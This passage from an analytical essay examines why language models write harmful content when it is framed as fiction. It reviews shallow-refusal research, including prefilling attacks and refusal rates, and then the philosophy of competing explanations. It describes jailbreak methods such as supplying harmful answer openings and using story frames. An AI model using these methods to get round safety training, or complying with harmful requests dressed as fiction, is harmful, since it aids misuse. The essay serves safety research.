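According to the shallow refusal explanation, which does not involve characters, safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few words of its answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the pretrained "base" versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with "aligned" versions that had also had safety training. These models are now old and small, but the experiments remain the standard evidence.

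They first found that both aligned models opened their answers to 330 harmful requests with a stock phrase of apology or inability about 96% of the time. They then placed such phrases at the start of the base models' answers. Without a phrase, the Llama base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully and the Gemma base model 85.4%. The most effective phrase lowered these rates to 2.1% and 1.0%, and the other phrases lowered them to between about 3% and 16%.

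The base models had no safety training, yet they rarely gave harmful help once an answer had opened with a refusal. Qi and colleagues explain that the models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues. Safety training could therefore achieve nearly all of its visible effect by making that opening likely, without changing how the models continue from it.

To check whether it had done this, they measured per-token divergence, which is how much the aligned and base models differ in their predictions at each position in an answer. At position k it is

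D_k = Σ π_aligned(w | x, y_<k) · log [ π_aligned(w | x, y_<k) / π_base(w | x, y_<k) ]

Here x is the request, y_<k is the answer before position k, and the sum runs over every possible next word w. D_k is zero if each word has the same probability under both models. It grows as the aligned model gives more probability to words that were unlikely under the base model.

In an example with invented numbers, only two words can come next, one that begins a refusal and one that complies with the request. At the start of the answer, the base model gives the refusing word a probability of 30% and the aligned model gives it 98%, so D_k is about 1.09. Several words into a harmful answer, the base model gives the refusing word 5% and the aligned model gives it 10%. D_k is then only about 0.02, and the aligned model will probably continue the harmful answer.

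Qi and colleagues computed the actual divergence along harmful answers that another model had written. In both pairs, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They also tested the consequence by supplying the beginning of a harmful answer and letting the aligned Llama model continue. The model produced harmful answers to 42% of the requests when given five tokens and to 57% when given 40.

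### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues explain why each of the two main training methods produces shallow refusal. When a model learns by imitating example answers, it learns from people, who do not normally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. When a model learns from rewards, it receives them for its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it almost never receives a penalty for what follows one.

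This is easy to miss because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive words. If training reduces the probability of a harmful first word to zero, the whole harmful answer has a probability of zero, even if the rest would certainly follow that word. The model will then appear perfectly safe in any test based only on complete answers to plain requests.

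*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation that applies even when the training data contain long refusals. In imitation training, the correction to a word's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. The base model may give the opening of a refusal a low probability, so the correction there is large. After the opening, the base model can largely predict the rest, so the corrections are smaller. Lyu and colleagues prove that the corrections nearly vanish if p approaches one. In the models they measured, however, p levelled off at around 0.5, which would still leave fairly large corrections. The effect is therefore probably real but weaker than the theorem suggests. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that later positions receive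 a weaker training signal, partly because they depend on a longer stretch of text.

If these accounts are right, training on the missing cases should help, and Qi and colleagues found that it does. They trained the aligned Llama model further on 256 harmful requests, often with the first part of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. Ordinary training data lack such text because it is incoherent. The training increased the divergence at later positions. It also cut the rate of harmful answers from 42% to 3% with five tokens of a harmful answer supplied, and from 57% to 4.5% with 40 tokens. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

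### Safety signals further into the answer

"Unchecked" could mean that the network no longer detects the harm, or that it detects the harm but does not act on it. Later work mostly supports the second possibility, though where researchers look complicates this conclusion.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that refusal is fragile in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time when 100 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place. The kind of additional training that Qi and colleagues proposed moved the weak point further into the answer but did not remove it. Models with this training did better at first, but refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens.

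The researchers then interrupted harmful answers and inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. This often led the model to refuse, and raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% even when the interruption came after 500 tokens. In models whose activations they could read, a simple classifier using the activations at these markers distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. The two kinds of conversation were much harder to separate using the activations at the last word of the answer so far.

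The network can therefore still detect, deep into an answer, that the answer is harmful. But the experiment does not show that it was detecting this all along. The markers may trigger a new assessment of the conversation, much like the one the network makes before answering a new request. They are also the strongest possible evidence that the Assistant is about to speak, so the persona selection model would predict much the same recovery. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to training that repeatedly placed refusals right after these markers.

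Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude more bleakly, in *From Shallow to Deep*, that the style of a compliant opening overwrites the signal that a request is harmful. They trained a classifier on Llama-2-7B-chat's activations at the end of the request, where it identified harmful requests more than 98% of the time. Once a compliant opening was in place, its accuracy fell to roughly 50%, no better than guessing. But the signal may have moved instead. A classifier trained at one position may fail at another even if the information is still there. The results of Zhang and colleagues make this more plausible, although they too found the signal hard to read at ordinary words.

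Other studies find usable signals during ordinary writing. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports that disguised harmful requests can look harmless in the model's activations, but that the activations move towards those of openly harmful requests as the model writes out concrete steps. This fits the swindler's chapter, where nothing is harmful until the letter begins. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes a similar latent signal and suggests that the model's tendency to write coherent text often overrides it.

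In models that reason before answering, an agreeable opening does not settle whether the final answer will be harmful. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that such models strongly favour an agreeable first word when they begin to reason about a harmful request, whether the final answer is harmful or safe. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a measure of refusal through the reasoning of several models. In those with poor safety records, it stayed high for most of the reasoning and dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-trained models showed little or no drop. The vulnerable point in the models with poor safety records seems to be the transition from reasoning to answering, which may come hundreds of words after the first one.

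### From plain requests to stories

Qi and colleagues used requests that asked for harmful help outright, and when they tested what happens after a harmful opening, they supplied the opening themselves. A user who asks for a chapter of a story supplies no part of the answer, so the model begins the story itself. Shallow refusal does not explain why the model does this when it would have answered the plain request with an apology.

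Applying the explanation to fiction requires assuming that the frame makes some opening other than a refusal the natural one. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this assumption about long conversations, where earlier turns can make compliance the obvious way to continue. As a remedy, they trained models to assess the user's intent and write down a decision before replying. Across five tests with long conversations, the average share of safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 60% to 90%, though wrongful refusals on one test rose from 10% to 20%. Even before this training, forcing the written decision to be a refusal made the reply safe every time. This is good evidence that an early commitment can control the rest of an answer, but it does not show what determines the commitment.

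The assumption is plausible for stories, since novels seldom begin with an apology. But something else has to explain why the opening changes, which could be a lack of stories in the safety training, a reward for finishing the chapter, or a change in who seems to be speaking. Role-play had already weakened the contrast that Chowdhury and colleagues measured just before the answer, so at least part of the change happens before the model has an opening to continue.

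Explaining fiction by shallow refusal also assumes, less obviously, that safety training has little effect at the point where the letter begins. Qi and colleagues measured divergence along answers that were harmful from the start, whereas the swindler's chapter may run for several harmless paragraphs before the letter. Safety training might have little effect on those paragraphs and still make the model more likely to refuse when the letter begins. Researchers could settle this by computing D_k at that point in chapters that contain such letters. A low value would support shallow refusal as an explanation for fiction, while a high value would mean that safety training still has an effect there but something else outweighs it.

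## What it means for two explanations to compete

Good evidence for one explanation of the swindler's chapter may or may not be a reason to doubt the others, depending on how the explanations relate to one another. Philosophers have studied this relation mainly because of inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting whichever explanation accounts best for the evidence. Anyone who reasons this way needs to know which explanations are rivals.

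### One death, four explanations

Harman (1989), in *Competition for Evidential Support*, imagines a detective, Dan, who wants to know why a man named Albert died. His evidence is the colour of Albert's skin, some bruises, broken glass and a piece of string. He considers four hypotheses: Albert died because someone strangled him, someone poisoned him, his heart stopped, or his brain lacked oxygen.

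Normally, Dan would treat strangling and poisoning as competitors, so the evidence would support poisoning only if poisoning explained it better than strangling did. But he does not have to choose between poisoning and a lack of oxygen, because the poison may have killed Albert by depriving his brain of oxygen. Dan can allow for this even if he does not know how the poison works. Strangling and a lack of oxygen are compatible for the same reason. All four hypotheses have the form "Albert died because...", so Dan cannot tell from their wording which of them compete. The same is true of explanations that begin "the model complied because...".

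Two hypotheses can compete without being mutually exclusive, that is, even if both could be true. Kepler's hypothesis that the planets move in ellipses and the hypothesis that they move in circles are mutually exclusive, as long as a circle doesn't count as a kind of ellipse. Strangling and poisoning are not, because a murderer could poison Albert and then strangle him to make sure. The poison and the strangling might even have killed him at exactly the same moment, in which case he died because of both. If competing hypotheses had to be mutually exclusive, Dan couldn't treat his two main suspicions as rivals.

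Harman suggests considering cases where one hypothesis fills out another. If Dan thinks Albert died because he was poisoned, and adds that the poison stopped Albert's heart, he has a more detailed version of the same explanation. If he adds instead that the poisoning led another person to strangle Albert, he has a different explanation. Perhaps hypotheses compete when combining them changes the explanation. Harman admits that he cannot say exactly when an addition changes an explanation rather than filling it out.

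### A measure of competition

*Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity* (Schupbach and Glass, 2017) defines competition in terms of probability. On this definition, competition comes in degrees and can arise in two ways.

Hypotheses may count against each other directly. If a detective knows that Smith and Jones are sworn enemies, learning that Smith took part in a robbery makes it less likely that Jones did. Hypotheses may also compete only because they explain the same evidence. Scientists have proposed both an asteroid impact and massive volcanic eruptions as causes of the extinction of the dinosaurs. An impact does little to make eruptions less likely. But if the impact is enough to explain the extinction, the extinction is no longer much reason to believe in the eruptions.

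Let H and H′ be two hypotheses and E the evidence. The first step is to compare how probable H is, given the evidence, if H′ is false with how probable it is if H′ is true:

r = P(H | ¬H′, E) / P(H | H′, E)

where ¬ means "not". If r′ is the same ratio with H and H′ swapped, the degree to which the hypotheses compete is

Comp = ½ · (log r + log r′)

The result is positive if the hypotheses compete, zero if they have no bearing on each other, and negative if they support each other. It is infinite for mutually exclusive hypotheses, so mutual exclusivity is one end of a scale.

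Schupbach and Glass prove that this quantity is the sum of a direct part and an indirect part. The direct part is the same formula without E. The indirect part measures how much of the support that E gives each hypothesis disappears once we accept the other. To find out only whether two hypotheses compete, and not how strongly, there is a simpler test:

P(H | H′, E) < P(H | E)

In words, H and H′ compete if learning H′ makes H less probable than it was on the evidence alone.

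Schupbach and Glass also used simulations to find out what goes wrong when someone treats compatible hypotheses as mutually exclusive. They generated millions of random cases, each with two hypotheses and a piece of evidence, and compared the conclusions reached under this mistaken assumption with the correct ones. The mistake seldom changed which hypothesis seemed more probable. When each hypothesis was, on average, at least three times as probable if the other was false, the two conclusions agreed over 97% of the time.

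The mistake mattered more when the aim was to find every hypothesis that was more likely true than false. Even when each hypothesis was nearly twice as probable if the other was false as if it was true, the method that made this mistake found less than 75% of them. Someone who assumes that only one explanation of framing vulnerability can be right therefore risks overlooking a second true explanation.

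### Two separate causes

An invented case shows how hypotheses can compete through the evidence alone. Suppose a model has written the swindler's letter, and an engineer suspects two faults: a software error that removed the system prompt (A) and a recent update that weakened the model's refusals (B). The faults are independent, and each has a probability of 0.3 before the engineer sees the letter. The model writes the letter with probability 0.95 if both faults are present, 0.9 if only one is, and 0.05 if neither is.

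| Faults present | Probability beforehand | Probability of the letter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.0855 |
| Only A | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.9 | 0.189 |
| Only B | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.9 | 0.189 |
| Neither | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.0245 |

The products add up to 0.488, which is the overall probability of the letter. A is present in the first two rows, so once the engineer has seen the letter,

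P(A | letter) = (0.0855 + 0.189) / 0.488 ≈ 0.56

The engineer then discovers that the update did weaken the model's refusals. This leaves only the two rows that include B:

P(A | B, letter) = 0.0855 / (0.0855 + 0.189) ≈ 0.31

The letter had almost doubled the probability of A, but learning B brings that probability nearly back to where it started. This is called explaining away. B accounts for the letter so well that the letter is hardly evidence for A any more, even though B is not direct evidence against A.

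The measure gives the same result. The letter is three times as probable with A as without it (0.915 against 0.305). If the engineer already knows that B is present, the letter is only about 1.06 times as probable with A as without it (0.95 against 0.9). The indirect part is therefore log 3 − log 1.06, or about 1.04 with natural logarithms. The direct part is zero because the faults are independent. Even after the engineer has confirmed B, the probability that both faults are present is still 31%.

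Independent causes do not always compete. Suppose either fault alone led to the letter only 10% of the time, and the other numbers stayed the same. The letter would then raise the probability of A to about 0.70, and learning that B was present would raise it further, to about 0.80. Each fault now has little effect without the other, so finding one is a reason to expect the other.

Under Schupbach and Glass's rule, two independent causes compete if the product of the effect's probabilities under each cause alone is greater than the product of its probabilities under both causes and under neither. Here the causes compete, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is greater than 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. In the altered version they don't, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 is less than 0.0475.

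The same issue arises in the debate about what killed the dinosaurs. Some scientists argue that volcanic eruptions are unnecessary because the asteroid impact explains the evidence by itself, while others argue that the evidence is much more probable if both occurred. The issue could arise for framing too, since Chowdhury and colleagues found that some components of a role-play prompt had little effect until they were combined with others.

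### A cause and what it brings about

Now let A be a gap in the model's training, and let B be a state of the network that this gap tends to produce. A again has a probability of 0.3. B has a probability of 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false. Only B affects the answer directly. The model writes the letter with probability 0.9 if B is true and 0.05 if B is false.

To find out what the letter shows about A, we have to go through B:

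P(letter | A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

P(letter | ¬A) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

The overall probability of the letter is 0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.22 = 0.373, so

P(A | letter) = (0.3 × 0.73) / 0.373 ≈ 0.59

Suppose the engineer now examines the network and finds that B is true. The letter depends only on B, so it has nothing further to add about A. What remains is to compare the two ways in which B could have come about. B occurs together with A with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and without A with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Therefore

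P(A | B, letter) = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63

This time, learning B makes A more probable. The explanations do not compete, just as poisoning does not compete with a lack of oxygen.

Here the explanations support each other on balance, because the measure totals about −1.03. The direct part is about −1.63, because B is itself good evidence for A. The indirect part is about +0.60, because the letter gives A no further support once the engineer knows B. Taken alone, the indirect part could wrongly suggest that B had made A redundant.

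The letter alone raised the probability of A to 0.56 when the causes were separate and to 0.59 when one caused the other. The engineer can therefore tell almost nothing from the behaviour about whether the explanations compete. The difference appears only when the engineer learns about B, and it depends on how A and B are connected.

Harman would object to any definition of competition that relies on probabilities. He argues that people who rely on inference to the best explanation use it to work out how probable hypotheses are. They need to know which hypotheses compete before they have the probabilities, so they cannot use the probabilities to find out. The objection matters in practice because nobody knows the probabilities of the explanations of framing vulnerability. But it is more about how we could know that hypotheses compete than about what competition is.

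Telling whether two explanations compete does not always require exact numbers. If A makes B more likely, B makes the letter more likely, and A affects the letter only through B, then learning that B is true can never make A less probable. An engineer who knew only this would know that the explanations do not compete. If A and B are separate causes, the engineer would also need a rough idea of how well each one works without the other.

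### Can rivals always exclude one another?

Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, defends the stricter test. She argues that rival hypotheses that look compatible exclude each other when stated more generally.

One of Henderson's examples is the ancient theory that living things can come either from parents or, spontaneously, from lifeless matter. The modern theory allows only parents. Henderson treats the theories as two different causal structures, rather than treating the modern theory as a special case of the ancient one in which spontaneous generation happens to contribute nothing. She draws each structure as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The ancient theory's diagram has an arrow for each source of life, and the modern theory's has only the arrow from parents. If the modern diagram is correct, spontaneous generation is impossible and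 not just rare, so the theories cannot both be true.

For framing, the rival hypotheses would be roughly "only this cause operates" and "both causes operate". Treating them as separate structures helps explain why scientists often prefer the simpler of two hypotheses, even though a special case can never be more probable than the general hypothesis that includes it. As a separate structure, the simpler hypothesis can be more probable. The two-cause structure can fit data produced by the simpler one if the strength of the second cause is set to zero. But it also allows many other strengths, most of which would fit such data badly, and this lowers its overall probability.

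Schupbach and Glass had already considered a similar proposal, in which the rivals become claims about the primary cause of the extinction. They object that each such claim implies that the extinction happened, so in that sense all of them account for it equally well. Scientists want to know how well an impact or eruptions would account for it. Henderson's diagrams avoid this problem because a diagram can show that one thing affects another without implying that either has happened.

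Their other objection is harder to answer. Even if we can restate hypotheses so that they exclude each other, the original hypotheses still compete whenever one undermines the evidence for the other. The engineer with two suspected faults could list four mutually exclusive possibilities, with probabilities, given the letter, of about 17.5% for both faults, 38.7% for only A, 38.7% for only B, and 5% for neither. (These possibilities concern which faults are present, whereas Henderson's structures concern which causes can act at all.) Adding the two possibilities that include A gives 56%, as before, and learning that B is present still lowers that to 31%, so A and B still compete.

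The word "only" can also mislead when one cause brings about the other. In the training gap case, A without B leads to the letter just 5% of the time. Someone who took "only A" to be the training explanation would be rejecting a claim nobody had made. Henderson could draw the chain from A through B to the letter as a separate structure, but A and B would then be parts of one hypothesis, not rivals.

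Her approach suits a researcher deciding how many causes to include in a model. Schupbach and Glass's approach is more useful for someone who has evidence for one explanation and wants to know what to think about another. It also fits the literature on framing better, because researchers seldom claim to have found the only cause. Wei and colleagues, for instance, proposed both coverage gaps and competing objectives.

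### Rivals that are both true

In their edited book *Conjunctive Explanations*, Schupbach and Glass use "conjunctive explanation" for distinct explanations of the same phenomenon that someone accepts together. Schupbach (2019), in *Conjunctive Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation*, argues that accepting such explanations together can be reasonable even if they compete, contrary to a common view.

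He imagines two burglars, Moriarty and Smith, sworn enemies who hardly ever work together. Moriarty always leaves a pendant with the letter M, and Smith always blocks a sink and leaves the water running. A man comes home to find his valuables gone, his house flooded and a pendant with an M. Evidence that Smith was there is a reason to doubt that Moriarty was, so the two hypotheses compete. Yet a detective should probably accept both, because each burglar left his own sign.

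Competition is therefore only one reason to doubt a second explanation, and other evidence can outweigh it. When the engineer learned about the weakened refusals, the probability that the system prompt was missing fell to 0.31. Suppose a separate check then gave a result that was ten times as likely with the prompt missing as with it in place. The probability would rise to about 0.82, and the engineer should conclude that both faults were probably present.

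### Why this rather than that?

All of these calculations assume that the explanations concern the same evidence. People can easily believe this when it is false, because one question, such as "why did it comply?", can stand for several. In an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton said it was because the money was there. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he was a robber rather than an honest man. Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher, makes the same point about Adam eating the apple. Hunger may explain why he ate it rather than throwing it away, but not why he chose an apple rather than another fruit.

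In *Making a Difference*, Lipton discusses a famine in India that a farmer blames on drought and a World Health Organization official blames on the government's failure to store enough food. The drought may explain why India had a famine that year rather than in other years. The lack of stored food may explain why India rather than some other country had a famine. Lipton concludes that an explanation of this kind must identify a cause that made the difference between what happened and the alternative. For example, an invitation from one university can explain why a philosopher went there rather than to another, but not if the other university invited him too.

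By this standard, a real cause can fail to explain a particular contrast. The model could write the swindler's letter only because it had learned in pretraining how swindlers write. But it had the same knowledge when it refused the plain request, so that knowledge does not explain why it complied with one request and refused the other.

Lipton does not discuss what this means for competition, but it seems to follow that explanations compete as explanations only if they answer the same "why this rather than that?" question. The farmer and the official are answering different questions, so each can accept the other's answer without giving up their own.

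Schupbach discusses a case of the opposite kind. In the 1840s, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why three times as many women were dying of childbed fever in one maternity ward of a Vienna hospital as in another. He considered the women's position during birth, their fear of a priest who often passed through on his way to the dying, and infectious matter on the hands of medical students who had dissected corpses. Each hypothesis identified a difference between the wards, and they could all have been true. They competed because they were all meant to explain the higher death rate, and any one of them might have been enough.

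Explanations of the swindler's letter that address different comparisons do not compete in this sense, but they may still contradict each other about the facts. If the official who blames the lack of stored food also says that the rains were normal, the farmer has to disagree, even though the two are answering different questions.

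## The argument that the four explanations answer different questions

If a farmer and an official can both be right about a famine because they are answering different questions, the same may be true of people who explain the swindler's chapter in different ways. Biologists and cognitive scientists often argue like this. They sort explanations by level of analysis, which is the kind of question an explanation answers, and many of them hold that explanations at different levels do not compete. For framing vulnerability, the argument has three premises:

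1. Every explanation answers a question.
2. Answers to different questions do not exclude one another.
3. The four explanations of framing vulnerability answer different questions.

If all three are true, the four explanations do not compete. But without a list of the questions, it is hard to judge whether they differ. Researchers have drawn up several such lists.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which people can understand a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents information and what steps it follows. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

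One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recall in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that addition is the right operation because shoppers expect the same total whatever order their items go through the till, which the rules of arithmetic guarantee. At the algorithmic level, the register might store prices as decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying when needed. At the implementation level, it might do this with toothed wheels or a chip.

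Suppose the register starts giving wrong totals. One engineer says it fails to carry, and another says a wheel has lost a tooth. Their explanations don't compete if the missing tooth is why the register fails to carry.

Ku and colleagues apply the three levels to language models. They put the training objective at the computational level and recommend starting there, because people wrote the objective and so understand it better than anything else about the model. In pretraining, the objective is to predict the next word. McCoy and colleagues inferred from this that models would do better when the right answer is common text, even in tasks where how common it is should not matter. When they asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29. People presumably write 30 more often. The model also decoded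 a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

The same reasoning applies to fiction. Stories rarely stop for an apology, which helps explain why a model writes the swindler's letter, even if we don't know which activations are involved.

### Where training history fits

Marr's levels leave out how a system came to be the way it is. Someone could fully describe a cash register at all three levels without mentioning how it was made. This matters for framing vulnerability because coverage gaps and competing objectives are both about what happened during training.

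Biologists routinely ask about history. In 1961, Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate causes, which arise within an organism's life, from ultimate causes, which arise over evolutionary time. *The levels of analysis revisited* (MacDougall-Shackleton, 2011) gives the example of male birds that sing in spring. One explanation is that their testosterone has risen, and another is that singing attracts mates. Both could be true, or neither.

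Two years after Mayr, the biologist Niko Tinbergen divided the study of behaviour into four questions. For birdsong, they are roughly these:

- Mechanism: what in the bird's brain and body makes it sing now?
- Development: how did this bird come to sing as it does, for example by learning from an older bird?
- Function: how does singing help birds survive or reproduce?
- Evolutionary history: how did singing arise and change over many generations?

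*Leveling with Tinbergen* (Bergman and Beehner, 2022) credits these distinctions with preventing many pointless debates. Nobody needs to decide, for instance, whether chimpanzees eat fruit because it tastes sweet or because it gives them energy. In 1988, the biologist Paul Sherman drew from the scheme the general rule that hypotheses compete only with others at the same level.

Similar reasoning may resolve some long disputes. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* applies it to the dispute over whether the mind consists of specialised modules. The paper argues that the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the evolutionary psychologists who disagreed with him were describing the mind at different levels, and that much of their controversy came from not noticing this.

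*Levels of Analysis and Explanatory Progress in Psychology* (Al-Shawaf, 2024) compares Tinbergen's scheme with Marr's. Tinbergen's question about function roughly matches Marr's computational level, and his question about mechanism covers both the algorithm and its implementation. His questions about development and evolutionary history have no exact counterpart in Marr's scheme.

### Placing the four explanations

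The coverage gap and competing objectives both concern training, which is the closest thing a language model has to development, so they answer Tinbergen's question about development. Persona attribution and shallow refusal mainly answer his question about mechanism, because they concern what happens while the model writes.

| Explanation | Marr's levels | Tinbergen's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | No clear place | Development |
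| Competing objectives | Computational, if the rewards define the problem the model solves | Development |
| Persona attribution | Algorithmic | Mechanism |
| Shallow refusal | Algorithmic | Mechanism |

Framing vulnerability is a failure, so none of the four explanations answers Tinbergen's question about function. Al-Shawaf discusses a similar failure in birds. Some species lay their eggs in the nests of others, and the foster mother then feeds a chick that may kill her own. This does not benefit her, but she normally benefits from the rule that leads her to do it. She feeds chicks according to how loudly they beg and how bright their mouths are, and the intruder provides those signals. Likewise, it is useful for a model to write convincing villains, and the letter is a by-product.

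Following Ku and colleagues, we can put the rewards for helpfulness and safety at the computational level, but the "if" in the table matters because those rewards only show what developers encouraged during training. The finished model may be solving a different problem, for instance if it has learned to refuse anything that looks like role-play. A defender of Marr could also include the coverage gap by counting the range of training requests as part of the problem. This would record that stories were missing from the safety training, but it would not explain how the model came to respond to stories as it does.

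Mayr's distinction gives a less stable result, because it depends on when a model's life begins. If training is part of a model's life, all four explanations are proximate, and Sherman's rule does not separate any of them. If a model's life begins when its developer releases it, the two training explanations are ultimate. It is hard to see what fact about language models could settle which starting point is right.

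Biologists have had similar trouble with Mayr's terms. According to the *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, Haig argues that people have talked past each other because "proximate versus ultimate" combines two contrasts, one between immediate and historical causes and one between mechanism and function. Laland and colleagues (2013), in *More on how and why*, agree that biologists should drop the term "ultimate causation" and refer to function, mechanism and evolutionary history instead.

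Bergman and Beehner propose a different division with only two parts, causes and consequences. Causes include mechanism, development and evolutionary history, and consequences include function. The four explanations of framing vulnerability would then all count as causes, because they all concern what led to the letter.

How finely someone divides the levels therefore partly determines whether two explanations are at different levels, but it should not affect whether they compete. Bergman and Beehner's scheme suggests a better reason why a training explanation might not compete with an explanation of how the trained model operates. They describe causes as a continuum in which each earlier cause leads to a later one, and two explanations can identify causes at different points along it.

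### Can one event have two complete explanations?

In *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, an essay first published in English in 1989, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim (1990) defends the principle of explanatory exclusion: no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation.

Kim wrote about human action. If events in a man's nervous system are enough to make him climb a ladder, he would have climbed it whatever else was true, so his reasons for climbing seem to have nothing left to explain. If the same is true of language models, a full account of the activations behind the swindler's letter might leave nothing for the swindler's persona to explain.

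The principle is also a problem for the idea that explanations are answers to questions. *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (Moore, 2016) describes Kim as holding that an explanation is correct only because the cause it cites stands in some objective relation to the event. Two explanations that answer different questions about the letter would therefore still be explaining the same letter.

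McIntyre (2002), in *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion*, objects that we explain an event only as described in a certain way. "The model wrote the letter for a novel after refusing to write it outright" and "the model kept going when it reached the letter" describe the same text but call for different explanations. This objection is not decisive. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, examine the standard replies to Kim that find two things to explain where he finds one, and conclude that none entirely succeeds.

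The argument about framing does not require settling this debate, because Kim's original principle excludes a second explanation only if both are complete and independent. Kim never defined these words exactly, but Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, infers from Kim's examples that a complete cause is one that is sufficient for the effect, and that two causes are independent if neither depends on the other.

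Kim accepted that two explanations can stand together in several kinds of case:

- The causes are partial, so that each contributes to the effect and neither is sufficient by itself.
- One cause supervenes on the other, meaning that the first could not have been different unless the second had been different too.
- The causes are links in one causal chain, so that the first produces the second and the second produces the effect.

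He also discussed overdetermination, in which two separate causes are each enough to produce an effect, as when lightning and faulty wiring both start a fire. He suggested that either a complete explanation would have to mention both causes or such cases are exceptions to the principle.

Explanations of the swindler's letter can fit any of the three permitted cases. A coverage gap is at most a partial cause, since the model would not have written the letter if no user had asked for the chapter. The persona a model has taken on supervenes on its activations, at least if "persona" refers to something in the network's processing. If a gap in training left the network in a state where it can take on the swindler's character, the gap and the change of character are part of the same causal chain.

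The last case depends on the facts. If the character would have taken over even with thousands of novels in the safety training, the gap in that training did not cause the change of character. One explanation would still be about training and the other about the model in use, but they would no longer be compatible for the reason given. So showing that two explanations are compatible takes more than showing that they belong to different levels. It also requires showing how what one describes leads to, or depends on, what the other describes.

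### The stricter principle

Moore reports that Kim at first accepted mental causes as long as they depended on physical ones, but later came to regard this as a "gimmick", since the physical cause was sufficient anyway. Moore extends the stricter view to explanations, so that one complete explanation makes all others unnecessary, even those that depend on it. A complete account of what happens in the brain when we fall asleep would then make it unnecessary to mention tiredness. By the same reasoning, a complete account of the model's activations would make persona attribution unnecessary.

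Beakley replies that Kim's uncontroversial examples support only the original principle. They show that it would be strange for every action to have two unrelated causes, each sufficient by itself, but not that an effect cannot have two causes when one depends on the other. MacDougall-Shackleton more bluntly calls the general attitude "reductionist snobbery". He has met it in reviewers who dismissed hypotheses about birds' memory and attention for not mentioning cells or molecules.

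List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, go further and argue that whether a lower-level cause excludes a higher-level one is contingent, so it may happen in one case and not in another. They treat a cause as something that makes a difference. Roughly, F makes a difference to G if, in situations similar to the actual one, G is present when F is present and absent when F is absent.

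In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. If the triangle had not been scarlet, it would probably have been another shade of red, and the pigeon would still have pecked. The triangle's red color made the difference, not its particular shade, even though being scarlet was sufficient for the pigeon to peck.

Suppose that a thousand slightly different patterns of activation all amount to writing in the swindler's character, and that the model would write the complete letter under any of them. If the actual pattern had been absent, one of the other 999 would probably have occurred instead, and the letter would still have appeared. The letter therefore depended on the persona rather than on the exact pattern. An engineer who listed only the numbers in the activations would leave out this dependence, which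 is the most useful fact about why the model complied.

But the model might write the complete letter under only 300 of the patterns and keep it vague under the rest. The persona would then fail the first half of the test, because the model could easily have been in character without writing a usable letter. A narrower property that the 300 patterns share would be a better candidate. Researchers have to find out which case is real by changing the activations and seeing what the model writes, because philosophical argument can't settle it.

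Kim's original principle therefore does not refute the premise that answers to different questions do not exclude one another, and there are good replies to the stricter version of the principle. But the premise is true only in a limited sense, because two answers that can coexist as explanations may still make inconsistent claims about the world.

### Four explanations, but two of Tinbergen's questions

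The remaining premise, that the four explanations answer different questions, is more obviously flawed, because in Tinbergen's scheme they answer only two. Coverage gaps and competing objectives both concern how the model developed, while persona attribution and shallow refusal both concern how it works. The argument may show that explanations of the first kind don't compete with explanations of the second, but it gives no reason to think that the two explanations of each kind are compatible with each other.

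They do not necessarily compete, either. MacDougall-Shackleton argues that false debates occur within levels as well as between them, and gives an example from his own field. When songbirds hear their own species' song, cells in certain hearing regions of the brain switch on a gene called ZENK, which researchers measure as a sign that the cells are active. The response is stronger for some songs than for others, and researchers have two main hypotheses about why.

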